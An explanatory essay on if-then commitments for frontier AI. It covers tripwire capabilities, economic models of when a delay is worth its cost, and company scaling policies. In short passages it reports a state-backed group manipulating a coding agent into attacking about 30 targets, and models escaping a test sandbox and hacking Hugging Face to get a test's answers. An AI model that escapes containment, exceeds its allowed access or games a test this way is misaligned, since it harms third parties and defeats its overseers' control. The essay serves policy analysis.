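# Preparing for AI risks to international security without unnecessarily slowing AI development

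## Why guarding against AI dangers can slow AI development, and what an if-then commitment is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about biology and work through long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models.

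The skills that make a frontier model useful to a biologist or a network engineer can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Guarding against that takes testing, protective work and sometimes waiting, all of which can slow AI development. An if-then commitment is meant to limit the delay to what the danger requires. A company promises, or a government rules, that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer will not proceed until specified safeguards are in place.

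### Three dangers to international security

The debate is mainly about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. There are now real incidents in each area, though they differ considerably in what they prove.

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign run mostly by AI. According to Fortune (2025), the company attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had manipulated Anthropic's coding tool into trying to break into about 30 targets around the world. Earlier attackers had asked AI for advice, but in this campaign the AI carried out the attacks.

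The evidence on biological misuse is less clear. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists it among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes five cases. Anthropic responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. But the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, because the biology that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. The cases show that people seek help with such research from AI models and that a developer may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, but they don't show that a model has brought anyone close to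 a weapon.

The first public case of loss of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the intrusion. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds the more worrying detail that OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack in public.

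### Acting too late, and delaying for nothing

Anyone who sets rules for AI can act too late, after the harm is done, or hold back something useful because of a danger that does not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this predicament an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly and is hard to interpret. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

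The main argument against waiting is that safeguards take time to develop, so a government that starts work only once the threat is plain will not have them when it needs them. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) makes this argument and adds that a catastrophe could turn the public against AI altogether, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear energy back for decades. On that view, acting too late also slows AI development, later and more crudely than early safeguards would.

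Restricting AI too much also does harm, which is easier to overlook because people rarely notice a delayed benefit, such as a drug that arrives two years late. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive restriction would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations. Safeguards can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes that during the July attack, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse the intrusion and plan its defence, because US companies limit access to their most sophisticated systems (Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*). The incident therefore supports concerns about both too little and too much restriction, since models had acted outside their developer's control and limits on access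 to models had hampered the victim.

A developer also cannot know beforehand how long a delay will last. Some safeguards require only money and staff, but others depend on research that may not succeed on schedule. For example, when Holden Karnofsky wrote about the problem in 2024, researchers still did not know how to train a model to reliably refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse nearly everything.

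### Karnofsky's formula

Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, is the standard statement of the if-then idea. An if-then commitment takes the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be ..." The developer also commits to delaying deployment, or development itself, if the mitigations would not otherwise be ready in time. Without the provision for delay, the commitment would have little force.

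The capability in the "if" part is the tripwire. Karnofsky discusses one example in detail, a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the expertise to produce a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still also want to. Someone with the right experience could probably coach a novice remotely, through conversation, pictures and video. If a model could do the same, anyone with access to it would in effect have an expert adviser, and many more people would be capable of an attack.

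Karnofsky's example of a tripwire involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. A model reaches the tripwire if its interactive advice would give such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

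The developer must then have two safeguards in place. It may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and it must store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither safeguard is enough alone, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot provide both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky says this probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs that a tripwire is near.

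By this logic, developers could not release an open-weight model with the tripwire capability, because anyone can download its weights. Karnofsky does not go that far, because open models bring large benefits. He thinks some risks might justify tighter security for closed models without justifying the loss of open ones.

Karnofsky says that whether a particular if-then commitment is wise depends on the details, and he assumes for the sake of example that the benefits outweigh the downsides. The answer also depends on conditions outside the AI model. For instance, tight controls on DNA synthesis might make some weapons infeasible even for a well-advised novice, and the same AI capability would then require less protection. If-then commitments also suit some dangers better than others. They make sense where prevention is possible and matters a great deal, as with a single catastrophic release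 of a pathogen. Harm that builds up over many small incidents may be better handled by noticing it and responding.

### Why people who disagree about timing can both accept it

Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is political, because people can support them while disagreeing about when, or whether, dangerous capabilities will arrive. People who expect such capabilities soon also expect a commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while people who think they are distant or will never arrive expect it to require little beyond testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls the approach "worldview-agnostic" because companies need only write a plan and test their models regularly until a tripwire is crossed.

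Suppose one person thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a tripwire capability will appear in the next five years, and another thinks there is an 80 percent chance. A general pause would impose the full delay on both of them, starting now. An if-then commitment would require testing now, but a delay only if the capability appeared. The first person would expect the testing but probably no delay. The second would think a delay likely, and would want it in exactly those circumstances. Both can therefore sign the same commitment while disagreeing about what will happen.

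The bargain works only if the tests are good. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attached this condition when it first set out the argument in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). If the tests constantly raised false alarms, sceptics would face the delays that the arrangement was supposed to spare them, and if the tests missed real dangers, the worried party would be falsely reassured. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, and that the framework may never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. Some on the other side refuse to weigh costs and benefits in advance at all, because they think the effects of innovation are too hard to predict.

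If-then commitments have another weakness, which comes from their being conditional. They are easy to agree to while the condition is hypothetical. Once a capability appears, someone has to bear the burden of acting, and the earlier disagreement about timing can return as a disagreement about whether the condition has been met. Something similar happened after the July 2026 hack. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a temporary pause in development above a certain level of risk, and several AI safety experts argued that the models involved may have reached it.

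### From company policies to the Seoul pledge

The idea of an if-then commitment predates the term. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, worked with several others, including Karnofsky, to develop what it called responsible scaling policies, where "scaling" means building more capable models. METR wanted each company to specify which test results would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it needed, how it would test, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments. METR presented these policies as a first step that companies could take quickly, and said it did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risks.

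Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever the company's ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet its own safety procedures. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind also had a framework by the time Karnofsky wrote his primer, which grouped these documents under the label "if-then commitments". His acknowledgements trace the term to an earlier paper, though others sometimes credit him with coining it.

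Governments took up the approach in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to February 2025.

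Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them, and to explain what the company would do if it reached one. In the strongest clause, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), still gives companies considerable discretion. They set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments "as appropriate". They can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, or the safeguards already in place, which makes the pledge looser than Karnofsky's formula. They may also change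 their approach if they explain the change publicly.

The pledge also covers only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, and this threshold rises as models improve. Karnofsky expected any given capability to become cheaper and easier to produce over time, so a later model could have a dangerous capability without being advanced enough for the pledge to cover it.

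### What has changed since 2024

Karnofsky judged that even the most powerful models of the time were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks to international security. The first companies to make if-then commitments were preparing for future models.

That changed in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, activating a stricter set of protections already set out in its policy, and called the step precautionary. Karnofsky's trigger was "if a model has the capability", whereas these companies acted because they could not show that their models lacked it. The companies' condition is safer, and a developer will meet it sooner and more often.

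Whether novices gain much from AI is still in dispute. A laboratory study in 2025 found that access to AI models did not improve novices' performance. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice had often been wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better advice does not guarantee success in the laboratory, where practical skill matters a lot, but the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026).

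In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the launch of its Astra model after internal tests found "critical" cyber capabilities that the company could not control, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026).

### Four broad policies

Conditional commitment is one of four broad answers to the two errors. The simplest alternative is to proceed by default, with developers building and releasing models as fast as they can and society dealing with harms as they appear. Schneier comes close to this position, though he does not think the models are safe. He considers controls and pauses "futile" because most apply in only one country, most do not affect models that people run on their own machines, and any American lead now amounts to a few months.

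A second alternative is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that escapes may multiply unless developers slow down, because computer security strong enough to contain advanced models will probably take years to build and capabilities are growing much faster than that. Under pacing, developers slow down whether or not a particular model has failed a particular test.

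The last is to halt development of more capable models until there is good reason to think the next ones are safe. In 2023 the essay *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that the campaign for a pause lacked a coherent policy, while responsible scaling policies offered a concrete one, with tests deciding when scaling could continue. Not everyone who liked those policies saw them as a replacement for a halt. That October, METR revised its own text after readers worried it would seem to call conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate pause, even one that could be achieved globally and reliably. It noted that its staff held differing views. A conditional commitment can also lead to a halt. METR thought adequate protection might require scientific advances that nobody could schedule if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so cause rapid acceleration.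 In that case, METR thought, a company's policy might commit it to an indefinite pause.

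## When a delay is worth its cost

A developer that makes an if-then commitment decides in advance when it will delay, but it still has to judge whether the delay is worth its cost. The simplest calculation uses four quantities: the probability p that a model is dangerous, the loss L if it is and nobody acts, the share r of that loss that a delay would prevent, and the cost D of the delay. A delay prevents an average loss of p × r × L, so it is worthwhile when that product is greater than D. For example, if there is a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a delay would prevent 80 percent of that loss, the delay is worthwhile if it costs less than 40.

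Most arguments about slowing AI concern one of these quantities. People who favour precaution usually say that L is enormous or that nobody knows p, while people who favour speed say that D is larger than it looks. The share r gets the least attention, although it can determine whether a delay is worthwhile. If nobody improves the safeguards during a pause, the pause only postpones the loss, however dangerous the model is.

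### The case for precaution

Many legal systems have adopted some version of the precautionary principle. Its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2003) rejected this form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a regulator who has to avoid all risks has no permissible choice. The objection applies well to AI. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face found that limits on access to frontier models hampered its defence.

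Sunstein does defend narrower principles. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues for precautions against the worst case when it would be a catastrophe. People sometimes underestimate how much even a small chance of a catastrophic loss should count. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. Risk, where the probabilities are known, also differs from uncertainty, where they are not.

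His argument about irreversible harm bears more directly on AI. Sunstein writes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when regulators do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is a right, bought now, to act later, once more information has come in. A company that runs a model on its own servers has a similar option, because it can restrict the model next month if someone discovers a danger, but it gives that option up if it publishes the weights. This is a reason to demand more evidence before an open release than before a closed one, even when the models are equally capable. Delaying an open release does, however, deprive people of whatever they would have done with the open model in the meantime.

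The maximin rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. It looks attractive for AI because nobody can put a reliable probability on the worst outcomes, but it ignores the best imaginable outcomes, which are about as extreme. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which names AI as a possible application, warns of serious problems with the rule if eliminating the worst case would impose high costs, create uncertain risks of its own, or rule out large benefits or "miracles".

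Maximin also assumes that everyone knows which policy has the worst outcome, which may not be clear. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligent AI could reduce other threats to human survival, such as those from synthetic biology. Delaying it would then tend to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined.

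### The case for speed

The opposite default takes its usual name from *Permissionless Innovation*, a book by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. He thinks that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies, that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. He argues that governments that base policy on hypothetical worst cases prevent the best cases from happening.

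Economic theory offers some support for this. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between competing lines of research and finds that, in many scenarios, holding innovators liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them beforehand. But liability can also discourage innovation. Gans elsewhere cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law. The best reply to Thierer is that trial and error works only when society can survive and correct the errors. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter companies in proportion to the harm.

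Advocates of speed often compare AI with drug approval. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the United States began requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that far fewer new drugs reached the market afterwards, with little sign that those drugs were better. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. It is easier to accept that officials have an incentive to delay too much, because an official who approves a harmful drug will face its victims, while few people notice the harm from approving a useful drug late.

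Yet the same history includes the best-known case of a useful delay, in which the American regulator Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide while she asked for more evidence, and so spared the country most of the harm. The case for delay is stronger for AI in one respect. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, which mostly harms people who took it, but nobody can withdraw a stolen model, and the victims of an attack never chose to use it. But drug trials usually give clearer answers than tests of AI models, so an equally long delay for AI might provide less certainty.

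The most dramatic argument against delay is that people die while waiting for cures. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes these deaths in the harm of going without superintelligence. The figure measures the harm of a delay only if the delayed system would have prevented nearly all of those deaths. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. A narrow delay also does much less harm than a general one. If a company spends three months strengthening its protections against misuse in virology, cancer researchers lose three months of the new model's help but can keep using the old one.

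### How much risk economic growth can justify

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for the sake of faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by g percent a year and carries an annual probability δ of killing everyone. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes and then stop. It should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

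where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

Jones sets g at 10 percent, about five times the long-run American growth rate, and tries two values of δ that he describes as "completely made up". If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, which is higher than today's 6, so society should use the AI. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, and society should not use it at all. In the first case, how long to run it depends on γ, a parameter that measures both how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer and how averse they are to risk. With γ = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and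 accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 percent richer and would have accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

In a second model, everyone faces the risk once, at the moment of adoption. Jones calculates the highest probability of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| γ | 10% annual growth | 10% annual growth and half the mortality rate | Infinite consumption at once |
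|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk is acceptable, because extra consumption loses value so quickly that there is a limit to how good wealth can make a life. Living longer has no such limit in the model, and halving mortality makes a risk of more than one in four acceptable. So the wealth AI might bring does little to justify risking people's lives, but its medical benefits would justify much more risk if it can in fact cure diseases.

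Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the extra weight raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because many future people would also enjoy the longer lives.

Jones leaves out the possibility that matters most for an if-then commitment, that the risk could fall while people wait. He acknowledges that it might be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk as far as it can, and to do the calculation then. His model also equates the certain death of a tenth of the population with a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, because it also prevents everything that would have come later, and they would set the limits lower.

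### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States, facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, gave up nearly 4 percent of its economic output through reduced activity. He does not claim that this was the right amount. But American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

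If s is the share of national income to spend on reducing the risk, his condition is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first multiplies three deliberately low figures: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. The product is 1.8 percent. In his full model, the best share is 15.8 percent of income every year for a decade, even if nobody cares about future generations. The result is higher mainly because effectiveness in the full model is about 0.28 instead of 0.01. That figure follows from two assumptions, that spending could remove at most half of the risk and that spending one whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it.

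Nobody has measured these quantities, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third, it was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future.

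Income lost through a delay is also a way of paying for safety, and the same condition applies to it. Even if life is valued highly, the delay is justified only if there is reason to think the extra time will lower the risk. For AI, the amount by which it would lower the risk is the least certain number in the calculation.

### Whether society learns by waiting or by using AI

Another reason to wait is to find out how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. If people discover the flaw, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will happen.

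A sector should adopt the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (d − α)N/(ρ − G)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today, where O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current belief that the technology is flawed, λ is the yearly chance that a flaw causes the disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which includes the old output it gives up and the damage d beyond what the new technology produces. The discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies improve at rates g and G.

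Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Faster progress in the new technology can also be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster progress increases the possible loss, while a short delay gives up little of a very large future gain. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt the technology more quickly.

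In one numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is flawed, a flaw takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption takes this long in large part because people learn slowly whether the technology is flawed. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a flaw has fallen only from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

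Private companies would adopt the technology faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes on its use and a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk ones wait until a set date. They note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best. If-then commitments are meant to prevent misuse so that adoption can be faster.

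In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans objects to this assumption, which he calls "lab learning", in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology and so learn nothing about them by waiting.

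In Gans's two-period model, the case for adopting AI depends heavily on whether adoption is reversible. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. If using AI reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw it, full adoption makes sense up to about 39 percent, because the first period serves as an experiment. If nobody can withdraw it, full adoption makes sense only below about 15 percent.

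Both kinds of learning occur with frontier models. A developer can test in private whether a model gives good advice about pathogens, and has strong reason to do so before release because the knowledge cannot be taken back. Private testing reveals less about how people will use a model for fraud or which defences a new coding tool will strain. Gans's argument supports releasing a model to a limited group first and widening access as evidence comes in. It gives much less support to publishing the weights, because the developer cannot recall them if later evidence shows harm.

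### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the strongest case for accepting high risks, although it also favours a pause at one moment. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom does not present this as the whole of ethics, and in 2003 he showed that if all possible future people count, even very long delays can be right when they make extinction less likely. Commenters on the forum LessWrong questioned why he made the narrower view so central.

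His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then increases expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If success gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33 percent, close to the 29 percent that Jones finds for γ = 2 when AI brings rapid growth and halves mortality.

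Bostrom then allows safety to improve while people wait. If the initial chance of catastrophe is p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate k, the best time to launch is

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The idea is that each year of waiting kills about 2.5 percent of people, so another year is worthwhile only while it removes more danger than that.

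If the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work reduces it by 1 percent a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. If the work reduces risk by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about eight months. The best delay rises to about two and a half years at 50 percent, then falls to 15 months at 90 percent because the work is soon done. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace.

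These short delays depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom chose 2.5 percent a year because it matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people will die late in that period. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. With that rate, the formula gives a delay of more than ten years instead of eight months. The right delay would lie somewhere between, since the death rate rises as the same people grow older, but the basic model clearly overstates how many people would die during a short wait.

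Timing also matters because safety work may go faster at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. He suggests weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. The plan is much less attractive without the burst of progress, which is a guess. If the burst doesn't happen, a developer could hurry towards a dangerous system, learn little from it, and waste the time.

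In the version closest to an if-then commitment, nobody knows how risky the system is, and developers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The riskier the system, the more likely it is to fail each test. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which works better than any launch date chosen in advance. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

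He is more doubtful about pauses in practice. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, and if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance dangerously fast when it ends. He would prefer a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He thinks a law that allows deployment once a system meets safety standards might in principle be better than a ban, but he expects sensible standards to be hard to write.

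### An illustrative example with a test

These economists and Bostrom reach answers ranging from never using AI to launching it at a 97 percent risk of extinction. They differ mainly in their assumptions about whether the benefits are money or years of life, whether anyone can reverse a mistake, whether waiting makes the technology safer or better understood, and whose lives count. Very little of the difference comes from evidence about AI. A company deciding whether to hold back one model for a few months faces a smaller problem, and it may be able to learn something about the danger from a test before it decides.

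The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. As before, there is a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous (p = 0.05), a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 (L), and a delay costs 10 (D) and prevents 80 percent of the loss (r = 0.8). The developer also has a test that costs nothing. It flags a dangerous model with probability s = 0.9 and a harmless one with probability f = 0.1.

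If the developer never delays, the expected cost is pL, or 50. If it always delays, it pays 10 for the delay and still bears a fifth of the expected loss, so the cost is D + p(1 − r)L = 20. If it delays only after a positive test, the cost is

[ps + (1 − p)f]D + p(1 − sr)L = 1.4 + 14 = 15.4

The first part is the loss from a delay multiplied by the 14 percent chance of a positive test result. The second is the remaining loss from dangerous models that the test misses and from harm that a delay cannot prevent. Conditional delay has the lowest expected loss here, even though about two in three delays would hold back a harmless model.

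A weaker test changes the ranking, and so does a larger possible loss:

| Expected cost | s = 0.9, L = 1,000 | s = 0.5, L = 1,000 | s = 0.9, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delay | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Always delay | 20 | 20 | 110 |
| Delay after a positive test | 15.4 | 31.2 | 141.4 |

If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, conditional delay costs 31.2, which is better than never delaying but worse than always delaying. Conditional delay and always delaying break even when the test catches about 78 percent of dangerous models. False alarms matter much less in this example. With s at 0.9, the test could flag more than half of all harmless models before always delaying became the better policy. If delay cost more, false alarms would matter more, and a test that caught fewer dangerous models would be good enough.

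When the possible loss is ten times larger, a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models is no longer sufficient. Conditional delay is then better than delaying every time only if the test catches about 98 percent. Sunstein's concern with catastrophe matters here because the greater the potential harm, the worse a single missed danger is compared with many unnecessary delays.

The example assumes that the developer acts on a positive result and that the delay prevents most of the harm. Even then, the case for a conditional delay over a general one depends on how good the test is, and most of all on how rarely it misses a dangerous model.

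## Choosing which capabilities trigger safeguards, and testing for them

A test is useful only if it looks for the right danger, so someone has to choose which capabilities should trigger safeguards ("tripwires") before anyone can design the tests. Until late 2024, AI companies made nearly all of these choices, and they published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed a list of tripwires and tried to explain the reasoning publicly. He offered the list as a starting point and expected further analysis to rule out some of the candidates. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose thresholds he discusses.

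### What makes a good tripwire

Karnofsky's first requirement is a plausible threat model, an account of how an AI model with the capability would add to society's existing risks if it were widely available without special protection. His second is that the protection must be hard to provide. If a company can remove a risk quickly and cheaply, it should do so as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, with no need for an elaborate commitment. A commitment is worth making when the safeguard takes long preparation or new research, as with making a model's refusals reliable or keeping its weights from a foreign intelligence service.

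The potential damage must also be very high. Ideally the safeguards would prevent more harm than they cause, counting both their expense and the benefits they delay, but nobody can calculate that with confidence for a technology that does not exist yet. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The damage has to stay that high even after people react to the first incidents, which rules out many threats. If a model were very good at fraud, for example, banks would suffer some early losses and then spend more on detection, probably using similar AI, and might contain the problem before the losses grew very large.

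The last two requirements are practical. The description must be exact enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", Karnofsky's name for the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. The capability must also be one that AI might gain fairly soon. Karnofsky mostly considered things that some human experts can already do, and he imagined AI working through a computer, as a remote employee would. His cyber tripwires therefore cover finding flaws in software but not spying in person.

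Six candidate capabilities remained. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model could advise a non-expert, or it could raise a state programme with moderate resources to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023. Two concern cyberattacks. A model could raise the hacking of a state with moderate resources to the level of the top intelligence services, or it could find valuable new software flaws dramatically faster. The fifth is persuasion that achieves far more per dollar than professional campaigns do, and the sixth is automating AI research. Karnofsky was less sure about the two cyber capabilities. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, but many years pass without a comparable attack, and a model that finds flaws also helps the people who fix them.

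### A novice with $50,000

Which capabilities a tripwire covers depends on the numbers used to define it. In the example from his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky sets the threshold at a 10 percent chance of success for a novice with about $50,000 and six months.

Suppose that one such person a year makes a serious attempt and that a success would cost society $1 trillion, which is far less than Covid-19 cost. If the attacker has a 1 percent chance of succeeding without AI, the expected damage is $10 billion a year. A model that raises the chance to 10 percent raises the expected damage to $100 billion. The number of attempts and the 1 percent are invented, but with figures like these, safeguards that reliably stopped the model from helping could be worthwhile even if they cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

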